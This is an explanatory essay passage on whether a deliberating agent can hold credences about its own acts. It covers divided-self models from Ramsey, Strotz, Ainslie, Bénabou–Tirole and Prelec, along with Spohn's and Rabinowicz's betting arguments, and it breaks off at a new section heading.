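# Modelling a deliberating agent as parts that predict and bargain with one another

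## The question and the idea of dividing the deliberator

In decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, philosophers disagree about whether a person can assign a probability to an act while still deciding whether to do it. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives the example of a diner choosing between red and white wine. Suppose she remembers ordering red on seventy of her hundred previous visits to the restaurant, and nothing about tonight is unusual. Her evidence supports a probability of about 70% that she will order red, but she has not made up her mind.

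Whose belief is that 70%? The waiter can easily hold it, and so could the diner this morning, hours before dinner. It is an odd belief for her to hold at the table, because she is about to make the choice and won't make it by consulting her record. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) illustrates the oddity with a guest at a bed and breakfast. The proprietor can sensibly ask whether he will have toast today, which calls for a decision, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, which calls for a forecast. But if she asks both whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today, he hardly knows how to answer the second question. One way to resolve this is to divide the person, so that the forecast belongs to one part and the decision to another.

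### Credence, expected utility and betting rates

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a belief by how far its owner is prepared to act on it, and rejected the idea that stronger beliefs come with stronger feelings. On his proposal, someone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out the model he built on this proposal, in which a person's choices among gambles reveal both her credences and her utilities, the numbers that stand for how much she values each outcome.

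The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the credence that it will occur. Say the kitchen is serving either beef or fish, and the diner's credence in beef is 0.6. Red wine has a utility of 10 for her with beef and 4 with fish; white has a utility of 5 with beef and 9 with fish.

Red: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6  
White: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

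She should order red under the usual rule, which is to maximise expected utility. Neither line uses the 0.7 from her own record. That number would be an act credence, meaning a credence about which of one's present options one will take. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should leave act credences out because they are not used in such calculations.

We can infer a person's credences from the bets she would accept. A bet's price is fair for her if she would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price, and her betting rate is the fair price divided by the prize. In Rabinowicz's example in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), a person regards 90 as the fair price for a bet that pays 200, so her betting rate is 0.45. If her credence is also 0.45, she expects to break even, because a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 balances a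 0.55 chance of losing 90. Some combinations of betting rates guarantee a loss. If the diner's rates were 0.7 for beef and 0.5 for fish, she would pay $1.20 for a pair of one-dollar bets of which exactly one will win, and lose 20 cents whatever the kitchen served. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and none can be made against someone whose betting rates obey the laws of probability.

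The method works well enough for beef and fish because the bet doesn't affect what the kitchen serves. But a bet that she will order red pays her to do so, and if the prize is large, it will decide her order. Much of the early argument about act credences depended on this difference.

### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, summed up the sceptical view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses that go by that name. The weak thesis is that someone choosing between options does not give any of them a probability of 0 or 1. The strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The diner's probability of 0.7 is consistent with the weak thesis but not with the strong one.

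The weak thesis rests on the idea that if the diner is already certain she will not order white, white is no longer one of her options. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi objects to Rabinowicz's wording of the thesis because something with probability 0 can still be possible. In an endless run of fair tosses, for example, the share of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but a run in which it never settles remains possible. Levi's own version therefore requires only that each option be consistent with everything the chooser fully believes. Hájek doubts even this, since a diner who is certain she will order red is still able to order white.

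Versions of the strong thesis differ in how much they forbid. Hájek, who rejects it, takes it to mean that act credences are irrational during deliberation. Levi allows that a person might have them, though he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, and claims that she cannot also use them as betting rates to calculate expected utilities. An argument that act credences are useless in deliberation does little to show that they are irrational or impossible.

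The strong thesis has limits that its critics sometimes pass over. It covers only the options now up for decision, so the diner may have a credence about next week's wine. It also covers only unconditional credences. She may believe to degree 0.9 that she will order red if the waiter recommends it. In another direction, though, the thesis reaches further than it seems to. Suppose that her companion would like her to order red, and that her credence that he will be pleased is 0.9 if she orders red and 0.4 if she orders white. If she also has a plain credence of 0.75 that he will be pleased, then the formula that Rabinowicz gives for such cases yields her act credence:

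P(red) = [P(pleased) − P(pleased, given white)] / [P(pleased, given red) − P(pleased, given white)]  
= (0.75 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.7

So a defender of the strong thesis must also deny that she has the credence of 0.75. Spohn and Levi accept this, but Hájek considers it a drawback. He gives the example of a man who is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and whose wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. Under the strong thesis, the man is not permitted any credence that she will worry.

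The question matters more for game theory. Theorists often assume that the players have common knowledge that they are all rational. A player who knows that she is rational, and can work out which moves are rational, then knows that she will not make any others, which contradicts the weak thesis. Some results also assume a shared set of probabilities over every combination of the players' moves, which gives each player a probability for her own moves. Rabinowicz thinks that theorists can replace the assumption about rationality with a weaker one, that each player believes only that the others are rational. He knew of no similar repair for the shared probabilities.

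The strong thesis also raises a puzzle about the diner's earlier credence. This morning she had a credence of 0.7, and good grounds for it. At the table she still has and remembers those grounds, and she has learned nothing that counts against them, yet if the strong thesis is true, she no longer has the credence. Levi answers that she must give it up in order to choose. Rabinowicz asks how she can do so while she still has the evidence for it.

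The reason for keeping the evidence is clearer when the choice is harder than choosing a wine. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), discusses a case from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A second runner never gives up on training but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on either of them running. Vavova argues that the first runner would be mistaken to regard her 30% as the second regards his, because keeping up the training, unlike the result of a lottery, is up to her. But she would be just as foolish to forget the number. A smoker who knows how often attempts to quit fail, for example, can arrange for support beforehand. The same person therefore seems to need the bookmaker's figure without treating it as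 the bookmaker does, which is a good part of the appeal of dividing her into parts.

### Two ways of dividing the agent

One way to divide the agent is by time. The diner at breakfast counts as an earlier self and the diner at dinner as a later one, and the 0.7 is the earlier self's credence about what the later self will do. That credence is then no stranger than the waiter's. Ramsey hinted at this division in a 1929 footnote, where he wrote that one can treat one's own future act as an intellectual problem, but "only by dissociating one's future self". Levi's view was similar, since he let a person predict her choices at other times just as she predicts other people's. He did not speak of selves or parts, so calling his view a division of the agent is an interpretation.

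The other approach divides the agent into parts that exist at the same time. A predicting part holds the credences, including credences about what the agent will do, and a choosing part produces the act. An act credence is then one part's estimate of what the other will produce. Rabinowicz describes a "credence module" and a separate module for choice, and offers them as a milder reading of the two theses, on which the prediction is still in the diner's head but her choosing part has no access to it. Liu and Price put the predicting part outside the head. Their agent carries a digital assistant, Siri, which keeps up-to-date probabilities for his possible acts, based on his restaurant bookings, purchases and online likes. The man and the phone together have act credences even if the man alone has none. Liu and Price use the case to show how easily one can build a system that violates the strong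 thesis, but they have some sympathy with the reply that such a composite is not an agent.

Both ways of dividing the deliberator, into successive selves or into parts that exist at the same time, let us keep a probability for the choice without requiring anyone to assign it to a choice she is still making. A morning self can warn an evening self or limit her options, but the evening self can't reply, because the morning self is gone by then. Parts that exist at the same time can respond to each other, so the forecast and the choice can each change in response to the other. This makes the second kind of division more powerful but much harder to control.

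### What the division has to achieve

A long dispute between evidential and causal decision theory bears on this question. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it, so it counts what the act is a sign of as well as what it causes, while causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. The two theories recommend different choices in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Two identical copies of an AI agent must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because one copy's choice is excellent evidence of the other's, and causal decision theory recommends defecting.

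Evidential theorists seem to need act credences more than their rivals do. They weigh outcomes by their probability given the act, and the textbook definition of that probability divides by the probability of the act, so it requires an act credence. Rabinowicz thinks the difficulty is avoidable, since a person can have credences about what would follow from an act without having a credence that they will perform it. Ramsey had said much the same.

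Whether a division of the agent is worth making depends on whether it avoids self-reference, whether the whole agent stays coherent, and whether it helps an embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about.

An undivided diner's prediction is self-referential because it may affect the choice it is about. If she is contrary and orders the opposite of what she expects to order, neither "red" nor "white" can be a correct expectation. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a related claim, that a free agent's choice will sometimes be unpredictable even to someone with full information about her and her situation, and even if she leaves nothing to chance. Having a separate part make the forecast helps with the contrary diner only if her choosing part never sees it, because otherwise she will again order the opposite.

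An agent is coherent, in the sense used here, if she is not exposed to sure loss and a single set of credences and utilities could justify her choices. This standard applies to the beliefs, bets and acts of her predicting and choosing parts taken together. Suppose the diner's predicting part, going by her record, pays 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she orders red, while her choosing part is settling on white. Each part has done its job competently, but the diner is 70 cents poorer than if she had ordered white without betting, which she could have done.

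For embedded agents, the question of act credences arises in the design of the model. A common approach treats an agent's acts as inputs from outside the world, so the agent's world model predicts what would follow from each act but not which act it will perform. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) contrasts this with a joint model, which takes no such input and predicts acts and observations together. Meulemans and colleagues use a joint model for their agents, so each hypothesis an agent considers describes an entire universe, including the agent and its future acts. Such an agent has act credences from the start, because a probability for a whole history includes a probability for the acts in it. Removing those credences would mean giving up the joint model, which also lets one twin treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. If such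 an agent deliberates, it must do so while already having a forecast of its own decision.

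## Present and later selves who predict and bargain (1929 to 2010)

Ramsey's remark about dissociating one's future self is a footnote to a 1929 discussion of deliberation. People who deliberate ask what will happen if they do this or that. An answer such as "if I do p, q will result" amounts to "either not-p or q". With most statements of that kind we want to find out which half is true, but here the deliberator can make not-p true or false herself. Liu and Price point out that this is why Ramsey thought she needs no definite credence in p, because p is not "an intellectual problem" for her. The footnote gives "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as an example of a question that treats a future act as an intellectual problem.

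Suppose the diner decides tonight to give up wine for a month. Whether she will refuse a glass at a party in the third week is a question of fact, and she can answer it from her past behavior, as a friend could. To do so, she has to think of her later self as someone whose choices she predicts. Ramsey did not explain how a person does this, or whether it has any drawback for her.

An agent who predicts her own conduct may give up some responsibility for it. Professor Procrastinate, a much-discussed character in this literature, has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he always puts things off. If he tells the editor so, he is being honest, but he also sounds as if he were talking about an unreliable colleague. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, considers the charge that people who plan around their own predicted conduct are evading responsibility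 for it. He mostly rejects the charge because, he argues, imperfect agents have to manage themselves and so must allow for the ways they tend to go wrong. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, thinks philosophers have spent too much time on unhappy cases like the professor's. She begins with happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do.

### Planning around a later self

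Economists modelled the dissociated self formally. In 1956 Robert Strotz studied a person whose preference between two rewards changes as the rewards come closer. Whether it changes depends on how she discounts, meaning how much less she values a reward when it is delayed. Suppose she can have a reward of 6 on one day or a reward of 10 the next day. If each day of delay halves a reward's value (exponential discounting), she prefers the 6 both on the first day, by 6 to 5, and five days earlier, by 0.19 to 0.16. If she instead divides each reward by one plus the delay in days (a form of hyperbolic discounting), she still prefers the 6 on the first day, by 6 to 5, but five days earlier she prefers the 10, by 1.43 to 1. She therefore plans to wait for the 10 but changes her mind when the first day comes.

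Strotz described two sensible responses for someone who foresees this. She can bind herself in advance, for instance by putting her money where she can't reach it. If she can't bind herself, she can adopt what he called consistent planning, which means predicting what each later self will do and choosing the best plan that those selves will carry out. Suppose that accepting the review and writing it is worth 10 to the professor, declining is worth 4, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. The plan worth 10 works only if her June self writes the review. If her January self predicts that her June self won't, the best plan left is to decline.

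Strotz's planner is easily read as a divided agent, since each self makes one choice and predicts the others. Each self predicts only choices made at other times, which even Levi allowed, so she needs no act credence about her current choice. But the January self can influence the June self only by changing the options the June self will have. When the later choices are separate, consistent planning doesn't help. Faced with a known series of identical temptations, the planner works out that the last self will take the 6, that the self before cannot change this and will also take the 6, and so on back to today.

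### Ainslie's bargain

George Ainslie, an American psychiatrist, thought that today's choice could influence later ones even if it didn't change the options available then. He explicitly divides the agent into successive motivational states that compete for control of behaviour. In a review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures describes the will on this account as a bargaining situation among interests from different times, with no separate organ in charge. In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), Ainslie compares these interests to a couple who both want to save money, though each wants an exception for a pet project. Similarly, the diner's successive selves all want her to drink less in general, but each would like to be the exception.

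Later selves can't punish an earlier one, so something else has to enforce the bargain. Ainslie proposes that each self recognises her own choice as a test case. If she gives in tonight, she has reason to expect that she will give in on similar nights, and so to expect less of the future she was hoping for.

A small model shows the size of this effect. She chooses between 6 now and 10 tomorrow, and she counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. If this is her only choice, giving in is worth 6 and waiting is worth 5, so she gives in. If she will also face n similar choices later, each later 6 is worth 3 to her today and each later 10 is worth 5, so she gains 2 for every later self who waits. Her credence that any given later self will wait is p if she gives in today and p + r if she waits today.

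Give in: 6 + n(3 + 2p)  
Wait: 5 + n(3 + 2p + 2r)  
Difference in favour of waiting: 2rn − 1

Waiting is the better choice when rn exceeds 1/2, so r must exceed 0.05 with ten choices ahead and 0.5 with only one. Her general confidence p does not appear in this condition, but it limits how large r can be. A person who is already sure of her later selves, or has given up on them, learns little from one more night. Ainslie had made this point in 1992, writing that a choice changes a person's expectations most when she has lapsed often enough to know she has a problem but not so often that she has lost hope.

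The half-weight makes the bargain look easier than it is, because it counts a reward next year as heavily as one tomorrow. With the hyperbolic rule from the Strotz example and one choice a day for the next ten days, the later gains add up to about 3.9 instead of 20, so r must exceed roughly 0.26. But a hyperbola falls slowly at long delays, so choices beyond the ten days keep adding to the stake. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie argues that the hyperbola's relatively high tail can motivate a person to keep such bargains with herself, and that curves with a special weight for the present are inadequate for modelling internal self-control.

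The model also has trouble when the selves know which choice is last. The self who faces that choice has n = 0 and gives in. If the selves reason as Strotz's planner does, waiting at the second-last choice can't make the last self more likely to wait, so the second-last self gives in too, and so on back to the first. Ainslie's demonstration avoids this by stopping at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. He goes along the rows of a lecture audience and lets each person say "cooperate", which earns a dime for everyone in the room, or "defect", which earns a dollar for the speaker alone. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so it pays only if she expects it to bring about more than nine extra cooperative moves by later players. Each person plays once, so nobody can retaliate against her, but later players use the earlier moves to estimate what the rest will do. In practice the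 game worked poorly, because people cared more about how they looked to the audience than about the dimes.

There is better evidence on choices about money. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes an experiment that Kirby and Guastello published in 2001. The experimenters found two sums for each participant. She preferred the smaller sum today to the larger in six days, but preferred the larger in 16 days to the smaller in 10. They then offered her the immediate choice again and told her, truthfully, that they would repeat the offer four more times at ten-day intervals and that she could choose differently each time. This led 33% of participants to wait for the larger sum. Among those who were also told that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones, 46% waited, though with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.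 When a single choice settled all five occasions, 84% waited.

That last figure can be explained without self-prediction, since the participants had only one choice to make. The 33% is stronger evidence for Ainslie's theory because only the participants' own expectations connected the five choices. He calls the effect of the hint suggestive but hardly proof. His interviews gave the theory less support. When asked whether a lapse today would make tomorrow harder, people who were trying to break a habit said no almost as often as yes. Ainslie answers that the self-prediction is usually tacit. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because a prediction that people can't report is hard to detect or rule out. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) restricts the mechanism to what he calls resolve, which he separates from suppression, the effortful holding down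 of an impulse.

### Bratman's objection

So far r has been a difference between two credences, and that difference can arise in two ways. Waiting tonight may make the diner's later selves more likely to wait, or it may only be a sign that she is the kind of person who waits. In *Planning and Temptation*, an essay from the 1990s, the philosopher Michael Bratman objected to Ainslie that today's choice is only evidence about what later selves will do and does not cause them to do it. If so, the diner who waits for the sake of that evidence gives up a reward she wants without changing the later choices.

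This is the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, applied to one person's choices over time. Suppose that ten choices lie ahead and r is 0.1, but only 0.04 of that comes from her influence on her later selves, and the rest is evidence about her character. An evidential theorist counts the whole 0.1, gets 1 for rn, and tells her to wait, while a causal theorist counts only the 0.04, gets 0.4, and tells her to take the 6.

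Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, makes the comparison with Newcomb's problem, the best-known case where the two theories disagree. A billionaire offers someone box A alone or boxes A and B together. B holds $1,000. In the usual version, A holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw last night that she would take A alone, and nothing otherwise. Taking A alone is good news about its contents but can't change them. Arló-Costa (2005), in *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, also tests Ainslie's theory against this problem. Holton also questions whether "if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future" is accurate. Many weak-willed people could hold out for one evening, so someone who does it mainly to get good news about herself has weaker evidence about her future behaviour than she hoped.

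*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) explains willpower without splitting the agent into bargaining selves. In its example, you have a policy of one glass of wine at dinner, because a second spoils your work afterwards, but for a short time during dinner you would rather have the second glass. Bratman argues that you can rationally stick to the policy, because policies unify your life over time and so have a better claim than a passing preference to represent where you stand. You also know that you would regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. The account therefore still involves a prediction about a later self, but about how that self will feel. Tonight's choice does cause that feeling, so the objection to Ainslie does not apply.

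### Lapses that a later self remembers

Ainslie could reply that a later self sees what the earlier one did and responds to it, as the people in his audience respond to earlier moves. But the diner, unlike a stranger in the audience, may remember why she drank last night and how strong the temptation was. If she does, she learns nothing more from the fact that she drank. Bénabou and Tirole found Ainslie elusive on why a lapse should make further lapses more likely, and their answer is that people do not remember their own motives well.

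Their model covers two periods, which they suggest thinking of as the days of a weekend. For example, suppose a smoker can either smoke at once each morning, which is worth 3, or try to get through the day without a cigarette. If she tries, then in the afternoon she either holds out, which brings a benefit of 10 but also a craving that takes away 3, or gives up, which brings 4. A strong-willed smoker feels the craving at its true strength of 3. To a weak-willed smoker it feels, in the moment, like 6.25, slightly more than the 6 she would gain by holding out rather than giving up. On Sunday afternoon, with no further day to consider, a strong-willed smoker therefore holds out and a weak-willed one gives up.

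On Sunday morning she does not know which kind she is, and an immediate cigarette tempts her as though it were worth 5. Trying is worth 10 − 3 = 7 if she is strong-willed and 4 if she is weak-willed, so with a credence s that she is strong-willed she tries only if

7s + 4(1 − s) ≥ 5, which means s ≥ 1/3.

She is in fact weak-willed, but she started the weekend with a credence of 1/2 that she was strong-willed. If she gives up on Saturday afternoon and remembers it on Sunday, she will conclude that she is weak-willed, since strong-willed people don't give up in this model. She will then smoke first thing on Sunday and get 3, when by trying she would have got at least 4. If m is the probability that she remembers the lapse, giving up on Saturday lowers what she can expect on Sunday by m × (4 − 3) = m. Holding out leaves her only 6.25 − 6 = 0.25 worse off on Saturday, so she holds out whenever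 m is greater than 0.25. If she had only Saturday to consider, she would give up.

Each step is causal, since the lapse leaves a memory, the memory lowers her confidence, and she then doesn't try. Restraint on Saturday is evidence, as Bratman said, but it has an effect because a later self reads it and acts on it. This answer to Bratman requires the later self to have forgotten how weak her will was, which the smoker knew exactly on Saturday afternoon, in the middle of the craving. If she still knew it on Sunday, she would have no use for her record, the lapse would change nothing, and Bratman's objection would stand. (Forgetting can cause worse problems, as in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who can't tell whether he has already passed an exit.) Bénabou and Tirole support their assumption by citing studies in which people in a calm state misjudge how strong their earlier pain, hunger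 or craving was. They add that we have motives to misremember our weaknesses, and that deeds often leave a record that feelings don't.

Precedents can also have force without any forgetting. If the choices go on for ever and each later self will give in if any earlier self has done so, each self has reason to hold out, because a single lapse would lead all later selves to give in. Bénabou and Tirole prefer to avoid this kind of model because it permits infinitely many patterns of behaviour and gives little basis for predicting which will occur. The threat is also fragile, since after a lapse the remaining selves would do better to forgive it and start again, whereas a loss of self-confidence is harder to undo by agreement.

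In the model, outside control in the first period never makes a person more likely to test her will in the second, and it sometimes makes her less likely to. If somebody locks the cigarettes away on Saturday, the smoker gets through the day but learns nothing about her will, because she had no choice. Neither Strotz's planning nor a simple theory of habit would lead us to expect this. In other versions of the model, people are so afraid of looking weak to themselves that they refuse small pleasures they would have been better off allowing. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain miserliness and compulsive work.

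Neither of the smoker's selves needs a credence about the choice it is currently making. Saturday's self predicts how Sunday's self will respond, and Sunday's self draws conclusions about a choice already made. The strong thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction could be true of each self even if the person as a whole makes many predictions about what she will do.

### One part acts and another infers

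Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec placed the two parties in the same person at the same moment. The model they developed from 1995 onwards starts from an experiment that Quattrone and Tversky published in 1984. Subjects held a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told some of them that a certain heart condition increases tolerance for cold after exercise, and told others that it reduces it. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, the subjects repeated the test. Most subjects' tolerance shifted in the direction that would indicate a healthy heart, though how long they held out had no effect on their hearts.

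Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe the model as an interaction between an actor and an interpreter. The actor chooses, from motives that the interpreter can't see. The interpreter observes the choice, infers what sort of person would have made it, and issues a grade, which the actor feels as pleasure or distress. The interpreter has no stake in the grade except that it should be correct. The value of an act x to the actor is

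V(x) = u(x, t) + w Σ v(s) P(s | x).

Here t is the true value of a hidden characteristic, such as tolerance for cold, and u(x, t) is the ordinary satisfaction that the act x brings to a person with that characteristic. The sum runs over the possible values s of the characteristic, where P(s | x) is the interpreter's credence in s after seeing the act and v(s) is how welcome the news of s would be. The weight w is how much the news matters compared with everything else.

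The second term resembles evidential decision theory, since it rates an act by the news it brings. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec warn against equating the two, because the first term of their formula also depends on the actor's true characteristic, which the evidential formula leaves out. The act itself causes the feeling of relief, and this second difference matters for Bratman's objection. Keeping a hand in the water can't improve the subject's heart, but it can reduce the subject's worry about it for a few minutes, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to leave that out.

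How much relief the subject gets depends on what the interpreter knows about the actor. Under the face-value rule, the interpreter treats each act as sincere, as if only the first term had produced it, so self-deception always succeeds. Under the rational rule, the interpreter knows that the actor is trying to get a good grade and discounts the evidence accordingly. The actor may keep trying even then. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a doctoral student who, with nothing to show for half a dozen years' work, announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When a friend laughed, she threw a glass of sherry in his face. Her announcement may not have convinced even herself, but she had to keep making it because the opposite announcement, that she would not finish, would have been entirely believable.

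This model explicitly divides the agent into parts that exist at the same time. The actor is a choosing part, but the interpreter is a predicting part only in a loose sense. It reasons backwards from an act to the characteristic behind it, and the model doesn't require it to forecast the act. If any part forecasts, it is the actor, who has to anticipate what the interpreter will conclude. The model works only if the interpreter lacks direct access to t, much as Sunday's smoker had to have forgotten Saturday's craving. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest a purpose for this ignorance. On a long project a person has to reward herself for progress before she has any results, and the part that gives the rewards is harder to corrupt if it judges only by what an outsider could see.

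### The experiment with Korean characters

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec had 85 students at Princeton, all unfamiliar with Korean script, classify 100 Korean characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". A classification was correct if it matched the majority opinion of an earlier group. In a second phase, the students saw the same characters in a different order. Before each one appeared, they had to guess whether it would be male or female, and they could do no better than chance. Then they saw the character and classified it again. Every correct classification or guess earned two cents, and the students didn't learn their scores until the end.

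A student who has guessed "male" and then sees a female-looking character can admit the mistake or decide that the character looks male after all. Classifying the character as male doesn't make the guess correct, but it gives the student some reason to think it was. A $40 bonus varied the strength of this temptation. In one group it went to the three students with the most accurate second classifications, and in the other to the three with the most accurate guesses. The model implies that students in the second group should more often classify characters to fit their guesses.

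Mijović-Prelec and Prelec sorted the trials by whether the second classification agreed with the first and with the guess:

| Second classification | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both ("consistent") | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Drops the first to match the guess ("self-deceptive") | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Keeps the first and contradicts the guess ("honest") | 27.8% | 24.3% |
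| Contradicts both ("inconsistent") | 11.7% | 8.6% |

Trials where the guess agreed with the first judgement give a baseline, because students had no motive to change their minds. In the group with a bonus for classifying, students reversed their first judgement in about 40% of the trials where the guess contradicted it and 22% of those where the guess agreed. In the group with a bonus for guessing, the rates were about 49% and 16%. Tested individually, 53% of students in the first group and 73% in the second showed a statistically significant lean towards their guesses at the 5% level.

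The 30 most biased students had started out as the most accurate, but their accuracy fell from 66.2% in their first classifications to 62.8% in the second phase. At two cents a character, this cost them only about seven cents. The experiment supports the claim that people will bias their judgements towards good news even when this can't improve their chances, and that financial incentives can make them do it more. It is weaker evidence that they will do so when much is at stake.

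The case for two ways of interpreting one's own acts rests on the students' confidence ratings. The 20 moderately biased students became more confident after a classification that confirmed their guess, but the most biased did not. Across all the students, the boost was greatest for those who confirmed about 65% of their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take this to reflect awareness. On their account, a student may not notice a success rate a little above half, but being right three times out of four is implausible for pure guessing. However, they inferred awareness from the confirmation rate, which is also their measure of bias, rather than measuring it separately.

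The evidence for separate parts is more indirect still. Alfred Mele has defended a rival view, that self-deception is ordinary judgement influenced by a wish, with no part of the mind deceiving another. A single mind biased towards what it wants to be true could also produce the figures in the table. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that the most biased students confirmed their guesses quickly, whereas a biased search through the evidence ought to take time. But a tendency to repeat the answer one has just given would also be quick. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec acknowledge that the selves in their model are "speculative", and that the same equations would fit two people, one trying to deceive the other.

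They also cite a case in which one response seemed to express two contradictory beliefs. A stroke had left a patient unaware of the left side of his visual field, and he was asked to say whether a target was present. When there was no target, he said so slowly, as one would after searching. When the target was on the left, he also said there was none, but so quickly that the two sets of response times hardly overlapped. Some process in him had evidently found the target and ended the search, even though he said there was none. This is stronger evidence for a divided mind than the Princeton figures, but it comes from one patient with brain damage, and the division it suggests is between detecting something and reporting it.

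## The arguments against betting on one's own act (1977 to 1997)

Ainslie's successive selves and Bodner and Prelec's actor have no credence about the choice they are currently making. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an ordinary, undivided person must also choose without one. Their best-known arguments concern bets. If the bets a person would accept reveal her credences, then the bets she would accept on her own act should reveal her credence about that act. Spohn and Levi thought that no bet could reveal such a credence.

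Ramsey thought betting was a "fundamentally sound" way to measure belief, but he knew it had faults. For instance, some people dislike gambling, and extra money means less to the rich. The gambles in his model therefore pay out in any goods the person values.

Suppose a gamble is worth 10 to the diner if the kitchen is serving beef and nothing otherwise. If she values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 6, her credence in beef is 0.6.

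Call this gamble A. She is free to accept or refuse it, and we might ask how confident she is that she will accept. As Liu and Price point out, Ramsey's method would need a second gamble, B, whose prize depends on whether she accepts A. Say that B pays 3 if she accepts A and 5 if she refuses it. In their table, with these numbers filled in, she has four possibilities. EU(A) is the expected utility of A, and γ and δ are the two prizes of B:

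| What she does | Utility | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts A and B | γ + EU(A) | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Refuses A, accepts B | δ | 5 |
| Accepts A, refuses B | EU(A) | 6 |
| Refuses both | status quo | 0 |

She will accept both, since that pays 9 and refusing A pays only 5. The table doesn't include her credence that she will accept A, because B just adds 3 to the payoff if she accepts A and 5 if she refuses. If we raise the 5 to 12, she will refuse A, but we learn only that she prefers 12 to 9, not that she had thought she was unlikely to accept A.

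Liu and Price compare the gambles to a bank of switches. The person sets each switch on or off, and an observer infers her credences from the pattern. If an extra switch pays according to how she sets another, it only changes her reward for setting that other switch. They see no such difficulty if B concerns some other occasion, such as whether she will accept A next month, or whether she accepted it last year and has since forgotten.

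### Same odds, different gains

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, compared several formal versions of decision theory and rejected any that gave probabilities to acts. This counted against the evidential theory that Richard Jeffrey had published in 1965, which treats acts as propositions like any others. Spohn used "act" to mean something that is completely under the person's control in the model. A walk across town can be an act if the model leaves out possible obstacles. If the model represents each stretch of the walk separately, the whole walk is no longer an act, and the walker may have a credence that she will finish it, given how the early stretches go.

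Spohn argued that if the diner had a credence that she would order red, she should be willing to bet on red at good enough odds. But when she bets on her own act, he wrote, she considers only what she stands to gain. She takes the bet and orders red if the gain makes ordering red her best option, and otherwise she declines the bet.

Rabinowicz illustrates this with two bets on an act that is worth 4 less than its alternative. Suppose white wine is worth 10 to the diner and red is worth 6, in the same units as money. One bet on red costs 10 and pays 15. If she takes it and orders red, she gains 5 on top of the wine, for a total of 11, which is better than white. The other bet costs 4 and pays 6. It would raise the value of ordering red to only 8, so she turns it down and orders white. In both bets the price is two-thirds of the prize. Someone with a betting rate above two-thirds would buy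 both, and someone with a lower rate would buy neither.

The mismatch can be much larger. A bet on red that costs 95 and pays 100 would be terrible for a stranger who expects her to order white. To her it is as good as the bet that costs 10, since both bring her 5. She would refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 4, although the odds are far better, because a gain of 3 doesn't make up for drinking red. So no ratio of price to prize separates the bets she would buy from those she would refuse.

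All this assumes that once she has bet on red she is sure to order it. Rabinowicz objects that betting on an act differs from deciding to perform it. If she might still order white after betting, the bet that costs 95 is worth buying only if she is about 99% sure of following through. She could be sure if she were certain of her own rationality, but that certainty conflicts with the weak thesis here, just as it does in game theory. Spohn surely did not want to defend the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

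Rabinowicz therefore builds a version that needs only a high probability of following through. Before anyone mentions a bet, the diner is unlikely to order red. When someone offers her a bet that gains her 5 if she orders red, she becomes likely to take it and order red. Her response to the offer can't reveal her earlier credence, because the offer has changed it.

This version is more plausible, but it also implies that she has no credence about which wine she will order next Tuesday, which few people want to say. If someone offers her a large enough prize today for ordering red then, the offer likewise makes her more likely to order it. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this problem by supposing that she forgets the bet as soon as she has made it. He notes that a defender of the strong thesis could accept this solution for Tuesday's order but deny that it works for tonight's, because a person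 who bets and orders at the same moment has no time to forget.

### Levi's four combined options

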